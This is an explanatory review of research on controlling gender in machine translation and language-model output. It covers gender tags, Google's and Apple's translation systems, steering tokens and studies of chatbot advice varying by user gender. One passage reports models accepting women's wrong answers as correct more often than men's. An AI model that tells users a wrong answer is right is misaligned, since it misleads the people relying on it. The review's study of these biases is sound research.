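| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0 | 19 | 12 | 86 |

Even the best result is below 11%, but the test was stricter than it looks. For each of 62 occupations, five of the 13 sentences give no clue to the person's gender (one begins "An engineer works at"). Each of these sentences also appears with a masculine and a feminine reference translation, so the English doesn't show which form is wanted. Leaving out these 310 sentences, and assuming that all 86 successes were among the rest, would raise the best result to about 17%. The prompt that listed the new forms also included an instruction to use them "only if explicitly requested", and a model might not treat "their" as an explicit request.

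When the prompt merely mentioned neutral forms, the models tended to make every sentence neutral, even when it was about a man or a woman. Jourdan and colleagues therefore added an instruction to use the ordinary masculine or feminine form in such cases. A model trained with tags wouldn't need this instruction if its training data included enough sentences with each label.

### Neutral wording for someone who has stated a gender

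Making every sentence neutral can also harm the people being described. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025) defines misgendering to include using neutral language for someone whose gendered pronouns the system knows. By this definition, calling a woman "they" after she has asked for "she" is misgendering, just as calling her "he" would be. It could be especially hurtful to a transgender woman, because it denies her recognition that other women receive.

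The objection also applies to non-binary people. Saunders and colleagues mention that passive or reflexive sentences, which avoid gender by leaving the person out, can invalidate someone's identity. A person who uses "le" in Spanish may feel that "la presidencia" hides what they wanted to express. Savoldi and colleagues accept that rephrasing and new forms have different aims, and present their neutral translations as one option among several.

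One reply is that the writer can choose the tag in each case, such as "female" for the woman who uses "she" and "neutral" for a colleague whose gender is unknown. Sun, Webster and colleagues (2021) take a similar position in *They, Them, Theirs*, which presents their program for rewriting English sentences with singular "they". They want users to be able to state their own pronouns, don't recommend one form over another, and oppose systems that guess a person's pronouns.

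The reply is convincing for people writing about themselves. When the text is about someone else, the writer chooses the tag and may not know or respect that person's wishes. If a developer sets the tag to "neutral" for every answer, nobody chooses case by case, and the objection applies in full.

Users also need enough options to choose from. If a tag's only values are "male", "female" and "neutral", a writer has to use "neutral" for both a stranger whose gender is unknown and a non-binary colleague. Placeholders let the user choose between "le entrenadore" and another new form, but they can't produce a rephrasing such as "la persona que entrena", because the model has already built the sentence around a noun with a special ending. A writer who wants to conceal one person's gender and express another's would need separate tags for rephrasing and for new forms, each with its own training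 examples.

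## Changes beyond gender that a tag brings with it

A model learns a tag's meaning from the texts that carry it, so the tag comes to stand for everything that sets those texts apart. If sentences labelled "female" are more often about families, or use "actually" where others use "really", the model learns these patterns along with "she". Setting the tag can then change the topic, tone and vocabulary of the output as well as its gendered words. The shift between "pense" and "crois" in the parliamentary translations was probably such a change.

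### Conditioning on a label or changing gender alone

Let w stand for everything in an output apart from gender, such as its subject and its choice of synonyms. The probability of an output y, given the input x and the label c, is then

p(y|x,c) = Σ p(w|x,c) · p(y|x,c,w), summing over w

The factor p(y|x,c,w) is the probability of choosing "he" or "she" when everything else is fixed. Users who switch the tag usually want only this factor to change. But p(w|x,c), the probability of the model's other choices, also depends on the tag, and the model makes those choices again each time it generates text. To change only gender, a system would have to keep w from the original text and switch the tag only in p(y|x,c,w).

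Even a slight difference in p(w|x,c) between tags can affect every output if the program always picks the most probable word. Suppose a Turkish sentence can be translated with either "really" or "actually", and "really" has a probability of 0.55 with the male tag and 0.45 with the female one. The program will then use "really" in every masculine version and "actually" in every feminine one.

Adding gender-swapped copies to the training data reduces changes beyond gender, because each text about a man then has a counterpart about a woman with the same subject and vocabulary. Google Translate's first system with gender tags learned from ordinary sentences instead, and its engineers had to deal with the side effects.

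### Google Translate's tags

In December 2018, Google Translate began showing both a feminine and a masculine English translation for some Turkish sentences. *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018) describes how the system detected gender-neutral queries, translated them with tags and checked the results.

Detecting gender-neutral queries was difficult because Turkish can leave out the pronoun. "Biliyor mu?" means "Does he know?" or "Does she know?" but contains no pronoun that a program could look for. Small spelling differences also matter. Kuczmarski and Johnson contrast "Ondan", which can mean "from him" or "from her", with "On-da", which means "at 10". Google therefore trained a classifier on thousands of Turkish examples that people had judged to be neutral or not. It estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries were ambiguous.

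The system translated each ambiguous query three times, once with the token "2MALE" in front, once with "2FEMALE" and once with no token. The model produced the requested gender 99% of the time after training that repeated the rarer female examples. But repetition added no new sentences, so the feminine translations still depended on a smaller and different set of texts. Johnson warned that the masculine and feminine versions might therefore differ in ways unrelated to gender.

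The last step filtered out pairs with such differences. The 2018 disclosure includes the pair "Yuan, did he really say those words?" and "Yuan, did she actually say those words?" The change from "really" to "actually" is unrelated to gender, so the filter rejected the pair and the user saw only the ordinary translation, with whichever gender the model produced. The filter accepted the pair "He wants to make everything his own" and "She wants to make everything her own."

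Users saw both versions for only about 60% of the eligible queries, or roughly 6% of all Turkish queries. The tags controlled gender almost perfectly, so the failures must have had other causes. Detection errors may explain some of them, but longer sentences are also hard to match exactly. If a sentence involves ten word choices, and each has a 5% chance of changing under the other tag, the two versions will match apart from gender in only about 60% of cases (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

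Few users would have minded "actually", but a program can't easily tell a harmless synonym from a difference that makes women sound less certain or less formal. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* gives this as the reason for allowing differences only in gendered forms, since any others could encode bias.

### Editing a finished translation

In April 2020 Google replaced the Turkish system with one that translates a sentence once and then edits the result. Johnson (2020), in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, gave two reasons. The tagged system had failed to show both versions for up to 40% of eligible queries, because the translations often differed in more than gender. It also needed a separate classifier for each source language, and each took a lot of data to train.

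The new system checks whether a neutral phrase in the source has become gendered in the English translation. If so, a second model, called a rewriter, produces the version with the other gender. A final check confirms that nothing else has changed.

To train the rewriter, Google took a large collection of English sentences and had a program swap the pronouns. Some swaps have more than one possible result, since "her" becomes "him" in "I saw her" but "his" in "I saw her car". The program generated all the candidates, and a language model trained on millions of English sentences picked the most plausible. This produced millions of pairs that differed only in gender, and the rewriter learned from them in both directions. The rewriter produced the requested gender 99% of the time, the same rate as the tagged model.

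Google measured the benefit as "bias reduction", the percentage fall in the share of biased translations. It counted a translation as biased if it chose a gender when the source left it open. A drop from 90% to 45%, for instance, is a reduction of 50%. For Turkish, the reduction was 60% with the tagged system and 95% with the rewriter. For Finnish, Hungarian and Persian, which Google added at the same time, it was at least 90%. When the system showed two versions, it was right to do so 97% of the time.

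Rewriting avoids the side effects because the rewriter receives the first translation as input, so w in the notation above is already fixed. The tagged translation model generates the feminine version without the masculine one as input. Every training pair also rewards the rewriter for copying words such as "really" unchanged.

If the first translation gets the meaning wrong or describes a woman in stereotyped terms, the rewriter will copy those faults into the second version. In a few cases, changing pronouns and endings also isn't enough. In Russian, for example, "got married" is "zhenilsya" for a man but usually "vyshla zamuzh" for a woman.

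Rewriting also gets harder when the target language marks gender on articles, nouns and adjectives. Google extended the older three-step approach for its new English-to-Spanish feature while dropping it for Turkish. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* reports a test of an earlier rewriter, GATE, on Spanish, French and Italian sentences. GATE's changes were right at least 91% of the time, but its recall was only 27% to 50%, so it missed at least half of the changes it should have made. Such systems also give everyone of unspecified gender in a sentence the same gender, so they can't produce a male secretary with a female boss.

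### Apple's choice for each person

Apple's method solves this last problem by putting both forms of each gendered phrase into a single translation and linking them to the right person. It also rules out most side effects, because the model writes the words outside the paired forms, such as "estaba", only once, and they stay the same whichever genders are chosen for the secretary and the boss.

Apple's researchers used gender tags only to prepare the training data. In ordinary sentence pairs, a classifier marked the people whose gender the English left open. A translation model then received each English sentence twice, once with a masculine tag after each of these people and once with feminine tags. The model could choose only among versions of the existing translation that differed in gendered forms, so the tags couldn't cause other changes, such as replacing "really" with "actually". A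 program merged the all-masculine and all-feminine versions, and another model linked each pair of forms to a person. The final translation system learned from the merged sentences and needs no tags when translating.

In tests on six target languages, the system offered alternatives for 77% to 94% of the sentences that needed them. Of the sentences for which it offered alternatives, 81% to 94% needed them. It linked 91% to 95% of the paired forms to the right person. The human reference contained 38% to 62% of the system's pairs, although a correct translation can use different nouns.

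The researchers also compared the BLEU scores of the masculine and feminine versions. The gap was 5.3 to 12.5 points with an ordinary model and 0.8 to 3.2 with the new one. General translation quality was unchanged in German and Spanish and fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points in the other four languages.

Apple's Translate app has used a version of this method for its "grammatical gender" feature since iOS 17. According to Apple's *Improving How Machine Translations Handle Grammatical Gender Ambiguity*, users translating from English into Spanish, French or Portuguese can choose a gender for each person whose gender is ambiguous. The feature offers no gender-neutral forms, and Apple lists these and non-binary identities as future work.

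### Translation systems in 2025 and 2026

Features like these haven't made it standard to offer a choice of gender. *Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian* (2025) reports that Google Translate turned 91 of 157 gender-neutral English words into masculine forms and 32 into feminine ones. Google had announced in 2018 that it would show both forms for single words in this language pair, so website users may have seen an alternative that the count leaves out. But anyone who takes only the main translation gets nearly three masculine forms for every feminine one. The 2026 study of Basque found the same tendency in whole sentences.

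Neutral wording is rarer still. *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice* (2025) covers 21 translation systems and three translation directions, and only a handful of the systems switched to neutral wording when the source did not specify a person's gender.

Researchers who want matching masculine and feminine sentences from Google Translate still have to filter its output. *EuroGEST* (2025), a test of stereotypes in European languages, put sentences into templates that made the speaker a man or a woman, much like the phrase "She said". It kept a pair only if the two translations differed by at most two letters in one word. This filter removed accidental changes of wording but also many correct pairs. As in Google's 2018 system, stricter filtering gives fewer but cleaner pairs. The Slavic languages lost the most sentences, probably because they often mark gender on several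 words at once.

### Advice for men and women

Someone who tells a chatbot "I'm a woman" is in effect supplying a group tag, although no developer trained the model to treat the phrase as a control token. In English, advice addressed to "you" needs no gendered words, so any difference between the answers to a man and a woman is a change beyond gendered wording. No filter compares the two versions before the user sees one.

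An early large study, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), found few such differences. The researchers took real requests to ChatGPT and generated answers for users with typically female and male names. They found no significant gender difference in accuracy or clarity. A language model judged that fewer than 0.1% of answer pairs reinforced a harmful gender stereotype, and its gender ratings agreed closely with people's. The rate was highest in open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where it exceeded 2% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers, had made these biases 3 to 12 times smaller.

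An average over many kinds of requests can hide a larger effect in one kind. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked models for advice on negotiating a job offer. In 6,000 open-ended queries, the user was a man or a woman, aged 35 or 45, in one of three occupations, and always had the same qualifications. The models recommended a salary $2,408 higher on average when the user was a man rather than a woman, and they recommended more for men in all six combinations of age and occupation.

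The models also suggested that women and men ask for different things. Advice to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of the mentions of parental leave. Advice to men contained 61% of the mentions of stock options and 89% of the mentions of client engagement. A high percentage could come from only a few mentions, because these figures don't measure how often each suggestion appeared overall.

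A second experiment avoided this difficulty by having four models rank the same 25 terms of employment. Its 80,000 queries conveyed gender only through first names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salaries for men, with gaps ranging from $1,594 (Llama 3.3 70B) to $15,915 (Claude Sonnet 4.6). They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men. Born and colleagues then asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with a breadwinner or a caregiver. The more closely people linked a term to caregiving, the more the models tended to favour it for women (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.71).

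The models may have learned what men and women ask for on average. Born and colleagues reply that the users had said nothing about their families or preferences, so even an accurate average would be a guess about the individual. Under either explanation, the word "woman" had the side effect of introducing an assumed set of priorities.

### The same symptoms in men and women

Medical advice is a harder case, because gender can be relevant to a diagnosis. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same description of a two-week headache with blurred vision and morning nausea, changing only the patient's stated age and gender. The models had to recommend the emergency room, a doctor's appointment or self-care, and Wong ran each version 30 times on each model. The table shows how often they chose the emergency room.

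| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Gender not stated, 38 | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |

Wong attributes the gap to idiopathic intracranial hypertension, which is raised pressure inside the skull with no identified cause. It is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mainly affects women of childbearing age, which would explain why the gap disappears at 65. The models tended to settle on this diagnosis for young women and recommend an appointment, but for men they gave more weight to a possible tumour. Wong argues that the symptoms require urgent examination in either case because the condition can cause permanent sight loss.

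The diagnosis alone can't explain the results. Claude mentioned the condition for every 25-year-old of either gender, and GPT diagnosed it in 67% of the young women and 53% of the young men, a much smaller gap than in its recommendations. A possible tumour or other mass doesn't fully explain the results either. Gemini mentioned one for 87% of the young women but recommended the emergency room for none of them.

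The study used a single description of symptoms and didn't ask doctors what they would recommend. The three categories may also exaggerate the difference, because many of the answers for women recommended a doctor's appointment but included a phrase such as "urgent evaluation". Still, a patient who adds "I'm a 25-year-old woman" for completeness could get much less urgent advice.

### Tone and accuracy

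Differences in tone are harder to count. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) prints two answers from Llama 3 to the same question about leaving a job at the retailer Target. The answer for the man opens with congratulations on his "impressive tenure" and leadership experience, while the answer for the woman opens with "Wow" and praise for her "long-term commitment". This is only one pair of answers, so the differences could be due to chance.

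*It's How You Ask* (2026) provides more systematic evidence, though its prompts implied gender only through their style. Requests with wording typical of women received plainer and more readable answers, while those with wording typical of men received more formal ones, whether the task was an email, a job application or a resignation letter. The models didn't just imitate the style of the request, because the women's style was at least seven times as polite, yet the answers didn't differ in politeness.

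Stating a gender seems to have little effect on factual accuracy. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, gave four models multiple-choice questions in 18 subjects, telling each model that it was male or female or belonged to one of several ethnic or migrant groups. Only 5 of 720 comparisons showed a significant difference, fewer than chance would usually produce.

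The results changed when the identity belonged to the user and the models had to say whether the user's answer was correct. Wherever the difference was significant, the models accepted women's answers more often than men's, even when the answers were wrong. A student who is told that a wrong answer is right learns less. The same models often advised women to ask for substantially lower salaries than men.

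Longer descriptions of the user can lower accuracy. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), an irrelevant user profile reduced accuracy on mathematics, common-sense and general-knowledge questions by up to 4.3%. Some answers included the user's background in explanations where it was irrelevant. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) reports that profiles stored in a chatbot's memory significantly changed scores on a test of emotional understanding in 11 of 15 models, nearly always lowering them. The profiles contained more than gender, so the studies don't show the effect of gender alone. Further training on examples that separated the user's traits from the task reduced the problem without harming the models' general ability.

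### Gender or a change of wording

Changing "man" to "woman" in a prompt changes the wording as well as the gender, and any change of wording can affect a language model's output. In an example from Eloundou and colleagues, ChatGPT could interpret the abbreviation "ECE" as education or engineering, and the user's name affected the interpretation. When they replaced "5" with "some" in the request, the difference between the names disappeared.

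In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased a sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer in 14.1%. The difference was not significant, so the 14.9% is not evidence that the model is particularly sensitive to gender.

They recommend comparing each gender swap with a paraphrase that changes about as many words, because longer edits have larger effects. On one medical question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrases altered more of the text. When they applied this test to an earlier study of medical advice, none of its gender effects remained significant.

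The test can still detect a real bias. Yang and colleagues had models decide whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person to a woman reduced the odds of "professor" by about 40%, while paraphrasing the biography had no comparable effect. The gender change rarely altered the final answer, because most biographies pointed clearly to one profession.

Born and colleagues didn't use a paraphrase as a comparison, but the salaries in their study were higher for men in every condition, while random sensitivity to wording would raise some and lower others. Wong's result is less secure in this respect because all the trials used the same text. If the models were close to the borderline between an appointment and the emergency room, another small change might also have changed their answer. Three models agreed at age 25, so pure chance is unlikely, but the size of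 the gap could be different for another description of the same symptoms.

The way a model is given the user's gender also affects its answers. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) conveyed age, gender or ethnicity to seven models in six ways and collected 10.5 million answers. They tested for significant differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and characteristic. They found differences in 20 combinations when users stated the characteristic in their own message, in nine when the model was given earlier conversations with real people, and in only one when the developer's instructions included a name. Weeber and colleagues suspect that models respond to an explicit statement as if it were a request to personalise the answer.

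Among the gender groups, non-binary users had the most distinctive results. The models more often advised them to see a doctor, and on two tasks the models were in some cases more than five percentage points less accurate for them than for men. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect, past conversations and a short memory note such as "User is a Black male" as demographic cues. As its title indicates, a finding from one cue may not hold for another.

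Past conversations contain much besides gender. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), Llama 3 and Qwen 3 answered 10% to 20% of questions differently for non-binary users than for men, based only on earlier conversations. These percentages include every question with a significant difference, however small.

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) found in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* that, across three models, recommended salaries differed by only about $100 between gender groups but by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of a conversation predicted the advice better than the user's gender did. If a group talks about some topics more than others, a model can treat that group's members differently without recognising the group.

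Stating a gender therefore carries a risk even when the user wants it to affect only the grammar. A Spanish speaker might tell a chatbot that she is a woman so that it writes "cansada" rather than "cansado" for "tired", and get different career advice as well. A developer could reduce this risk as Google did, by having the model write the advice without her gender and then changing only the gendered endings. This method wouldn't suit a medical question in which her sex affects the answer.

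## One answer, or the balance over many answers

A hundred separate stories in which every nurse is a woman may be evidence of bias, though one story about a female nurse is not. A generator that chose a woman half the time would produce such a run about once in 10³⁰ attempts, and one that chose a woman nine times out of ten would do so about once in 38,000. Whether the run is a fault depends on the balance the developer wants, which can be checked only over many stories.

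Models often repeat the same gender across many separate answers. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models invent over 1.5 million American workers in 41 occupations, with a separate request for each worker. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every worker the same gender. GPT-4 gave 99% of workers the same gender, and Gemini 2.5 gave 89%.

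The models didn't always favor the gender that dominates the real occupation. About 23% of American chefs are women, yet all four models made most chefs women. Gemini made 78% of engineers women, compared with 15% in the workforce. So the masculine default in translation doesn't carry over to invented characters in English. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) found that in stories about 106 occupations, women made up more than 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did in only 5.

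Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, traced this tendency through the training of OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They asked for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating a gender. After the model was trained to follow instructions, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high as before. Two later stages of training raised this to 2.77 and then 3.14, which would turn an even split into about 76% women. Carpenters and mechanics were still the least likely to be women. The instruction data contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of its mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. Simple counts of the training data would not have predicted the result, so a developer has to measure the balance in the output.

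### Fixing, choosing or drawing the token

A developer can fix the token, let the user set it, or have a program draw it at random. Each option replaces the model's own p(c|x) in the sum over tags from the first section. A token fixed at "female" makes every nurse a woman. If users set the token, each gets the gender they asked for, and the overall balance depends on their requests and on the default for those who don't choose. Drawing the token with a probability of 0.5 for each gender gives about 50 women in 100 stories, usually between 40 and 60.

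Choosing the control token at random works for invented people. If a user asks for a birthday poem for her sister, who is a nurse, the gender is already known, and a random token would be wrong half the time.

Stating the balance in the prompt instead works poorly, because a model that answers each request separately can't see its other answers. It would have to choose at random with the stated probabilities, and language models are poor at this. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on drawing values from 15 stated distributions, including a simple choice with a 70% chance of one outcome. Over 1,000 separate requests per distribution, 10 of the models matched none of the distributions. When the models wrote all 1,000 values in one answer, where they could see the earlier ones, the median model matched 7% of the distributions. Models also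 missed stated demographic targets when they wrote descriptions of people for an image generator.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that models showed a good grasp of the distribution they were asked for but failed to sample from it. Asked to pick evenly among "left", "right", "up", "down" and "fire", they seemed to favour "up". *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists several workarounds, such as having the model write a random string before it chooses, and trains models to follow the probabilities they state. Choosing the gender with an ordinary random number generator avoids the problem, provided the model then writes about the gender it is given.

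### Training a model towards a balance

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) distinguished requirements on every output, such as "be about sport", from requirements on the whole collection of outputs, such as "half should mention a woman". Its example was a version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies that model generated were about women.

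The researchers looked for the distribution that met the 50% target while staying as close as possible to the original model. The solution multiplies the original probability of every biography of a woman by a constant, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Raising the share of women from 7.4% to 50% requires a constant of 0.926 / 0.074, or about 12.5. The relative probabilities of any two biographies of women stay the same, so in theory only the balance changes. In practice, the researchers had to train a model to approximate this distribution, and it reached about 36%.

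Jiang and colleagues put the balance into a steering token instead. They used 25 British and 14 American occupations, each with 100 differently worded prompts for training and another 100 for testing. They trained four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to match either the real share of women in each occupation or an even split. The design builds on *No Preference Left Behind*, in which Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained models to reproduce the spread of opinions within a group.

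To prepare the training data, the researchers collected answers in the target proportions. If the target for an occupation was 99% men, 99 of its 100 answers were about a man and one was about a woman. They put the matching token, "0" or "1", in front of each answer. They paired each accepted answer with a rejected one, which had the token and text for the other gender.

The token loss pulls the model's token probabilities towards the target. If q is the target share and p the probability the model gives to a token, then

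token loss = q(male) · log[q(male) / p(male)] + q(female) · log[q(female) / p(female)]

The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With an even target and a model that gives the male token a probability of 0.81 and the other 0.19, the loss is 0.5 · log(0.5 / 0.81) + 0.5 · log(0.5 / 0.19), or about 0.24. It falls to zero when both tokens have a probability of 0.5.

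The text loss is meant to tie the answer to its token. Let R be the logarithm of how many times more probable an answer has become since training began, with R₊ for the accepted answer and R₋ for the rejected one. Let z be the model's average drift from its original state, and let σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ), which rises from 0 to 1 as u increases. Then

text loss = [1 − σ(β(R₊ − z))] + [1 − σ(β(z − R₋))]

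The constant β, here 0.1, sets how strongly the loss responds to a change in R. The loss falls as the accepted answer becomes more probable and the rejected one less so. Training minimises the sum of the token loss and the text loss.

When someone uses the model, a program draws one of the two tokens according to the model's probabilities, and the model writes the answer after that token.

A weakness of the text loss is that it never directly penalises a "male" token followed by a text about a woman, because the rejected answer's token also matches its text. With an even target, each kind of answer is accepted as often as it is rejected. Since σ(u) + σ(−u) = 1, the effects of acceptance and rejection cancel for any answer that appears equally often in both roles. The model may therefore learn much of the link between token and text from the ordinary fine-tuning that Jiang and colleagues carry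 out first.

### The error measure

For each occupation, the researchers compare the share of each gender in 100 answers with its target share and average the differences. If 81 of 100 stories are about men and the target is even, the error is

(|0.81 − 0.50| + |0.19 − 0.50|) / 2 = 0.31

They then average the error for each occupation, so a mostly male occupation can't cancel out a mostly female one, as it could in a simple total. Fifty stories about male engineers and fifty about female nurses balance in total, but the error for each occupation is 0.5, the worst possible with an even target.

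Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, found a similar problem in simulated survey answers. The model that came closest to people's answers on individual questions was slightly worse at reproducing how answers to different questions were related. A model with the right share of women in every occupation could make all the women young or all the men senior without changing this error measure.

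Chance also sets a lower limit on the average error. A fair coin tossed 100 times rarely gives exactly 50 heads, and its share of heads would differ from 0.5 by about 0.04 on average.

### Answers to a direct question

The main results come from prompts about gender alone, such as "What is the gender of the [occupation]?" The table gives the errors for British occupations with an even target.

| Model | Untreated | Target stated in the prompt | Ordinary fine-tuning | Steering tokens |
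|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.308 | 0.331 | 0.080 | 0.046 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.252 | 0.324 | 0.077 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.342 | 0.203 | 0.052 | 0.076 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.320 | 0.368 | 0.072 | 0.101 |

Stating the target helped only Llama-3.1-8B. With steering tokens, both Qwen models came close to the limit set by chance. For both Llama models, ordinary fine-tuning on the same balanced answers worked better than steering tokens. It was also better for Llama-3.1-8B with the even American target (0.049 compared with 0.091), and slightly better for Qwen2.5-7B.

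Averaging over the four models and both countries gives a clearer picture of where the tokens help.

| Method | Target from labour statistics | Even target |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.189 | 0.307 |
| Target stated in the prompt | 0.233 | 0.304 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.162 | 0.068 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.184 | 0.500 |
| Steering tokens | 0.101 | 0.069 |

Steering tokens and ordinary fine-tuning perform about equally well when the target is an even split between men and women. The tokens have a clear advantage only when the target varies by occupation. This is probably because the token loss includes the exact target with every example, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning each example contains one man or one woman, and the model has to learn the proportion for each occupation from these. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, 21% of American software developers are women,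 but the model's share was 8% without treatment and only 2% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Training with direct preference optimisation, a common method that teaches a model to favour one answer over another, made the model give every person the same gender whenever the target was an even split. The method rewards the model for widening the gap in probability between two answers, but an even split requires both to stay equally likely.

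Removing one loss at a time supports the doubt about the text loss. For Qwen2.5-7B and the even British target, the error was 0.05 with the text loss, 0.04 without it, and 0.50 without the token loss. The text loss did seem to matter for the American labour statistics, where removing it raised the error from 0.09 to 0.28.

### Stories

The method did not work for stories about a day in someone's working life. Jiang and colleagues had another language model, Qwen3-30B, identify the main character's gender. With the even British target, Qwen2.5-7B had an error of 0.34, or a split of about 84 to 16, both untreated and with steering tokens. Across all four models and both countries, the tokens never reduced the error for an even target by more than 0.01. Ordinary fine-tuning did no better. So the 0.046 in the first table doesn't mean that the model can write a balanced set of stories about nurses.

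Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model's own associations between gender and occupation become harder to override as the text gets longer. Length can't be the whole explanation, because tokens for a positive, negative or neutral mood reduced the error in stories for all four models, from 0.30 to 0.13 in the best case. If the program had drawn the gender tokens evenly and the stories had matched them, the error would have been close to 0.04, so at least one of these steps failed. It is plausible that the stories didn't match their tokens, given how the text loss works. The genderedness tokens in the fantasy dialogues had a strong effect on whole replies, but that model learned them from about 111,000 lines of dialogue, while the British training set here had only 2,500 prompts.

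### Unseen occupations and general ability

To check whether the models had just memorised a list of occupations, Jiang and colleagues trained them on one country's occupations and tested them on the other's. With labour statistics as the target, steering tokens had errors of 0.078 to 0.095, lower than ordinary fine-tuning in all four models. With an even split as the target, steering tokens had lower errors than fine-tuning in the Qwen models but higher errors in the Llama models (0.134 and 0.120). These tests again appear to use direct questions, so they don't show that the control extends to stories.

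The researchers also gave the two Qwen models four tests of general ability. Most scores changed by less than 1.5 points, and the largest drop was 2.4 points, on a test of following instructions. The general-knowledge scores are not very informative, because they were about 27% to 29% before and after training, close to what guessing among four options would give. Standard tests may also miss some kinds of damage. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) found that models trained to match the spread of human survey answers could lose other abilities, including creative ones.

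### Drawing the attributes first

A program can also draw the gender at random before any language model is involved. In *Tag-First*, Garrido-Muñoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Ráez (2025) used this approach to write synthetic user profiles, which developers need for testing whether a chatbot or a hiring system treats people fairly. The user lists attributes such as gender, age, job and religion in a file, with a probability for each value. The program draws a set of tags for each person, and a language model turns the tags into a description.

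Drawing attributes with a program requires no training, and the user can change the balance by editing a number in the file. Steering tokens require retraining the model for each new target. The program also draws each attribute without the language model's associations, so being a woman doesn't make someone more likely to be a nurse. This is useful for a fairness test but unrealistic for a simulation of the workforce, unless the user specifies how the attributes depend on one another.

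After the random draw, a language model discards people whose combination of tags is contradictory or highly improbable. Once a description is written, the model checks whether it states or implies at least 90% of the tags. Discarding descriptions that miss too many tags addresses the problem Jiang and colleagues had with stories, but a description with one wrong gender among a dozen tags could still pass. The check for improbable combinations could also bring back the bias that the random draw removed. If the model discarded male secretaries as improbable, for example, the final set would have too few of them.

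Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues generated 1,000 profiles and counted the adjectives in them. "Resilient" appeared 110 times for women and 45 times for men, "dynamic" 297 times for women and 151 for men, and "financial" 46 times for women and 75 for men. A woman was more than twice as likely as a man to be described as "resilient", but the researchers call the differences marginal because each word is a small share of all adjectives.

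Stories about one gender can also be more varied than stories about the other. When Gadhia and colleagues stated the character's gender, each of the three later stages of training made the stories about men more varied in content than the original model's. For women, the increase was smaller after the first of these stages and not significant after the other two. A set of a hundred stories, fifty of them about women, can therefore be balanced in number while the women resemble one another more than the men do.

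### Labour statistics or parity

All these methods require someone to choose the target. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (Shrestha and Srinivasan, 2025) defines bias as distance from whatever distribution the developer wants. Its measure compares the probabilities of short sentences. On this measure, Llama and Qwen chat models showed no bias relative to an even target but notable bias relative to American labour statistics. Jiang and colleagues asked models direct questions and found the opposite, with untreated models closer to the labour statistics. Whether a model counts as biased therefore depends on both the target and how the model is tested.

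The main argument for using labour statistics is accuracy. If a company simulated customers for an electricians' tool, a set that was half women would mislead it. Shrestha and Srinivasan also mention health chatbots and precision medicine, where biological differences can make equal treatment undesirable. These examples support using accurate figures about patients, but they have little bearing on the gender of a nurse in a story.

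The argument for parity is that repeating the present balance helps to preserve it. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that labour statistics reflect past inequities, and cite research in which people were less likely to imagine themselves in a profession where they didn't see people like themselves. In fiction, matching the statistics can also hide a minority almost completely. About 4% of American workers in construction and extraction are women. If stories match that share, someone who reads ten stories about such workers has a 66% chance of never reading about a woman (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). With an even split, the chance is about 0.1%.

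Parity can mislead too. Van der Linden and colleagues mention "diversity washing", in which pictures or texts suggest that a group is better represented than it is. A student who saw only balanced engineering teams might overestimate how many women work in the field. This objection seems more serious for a report about engineering than for a children's story, because few readers take a story's characters as a sample of the workforce.

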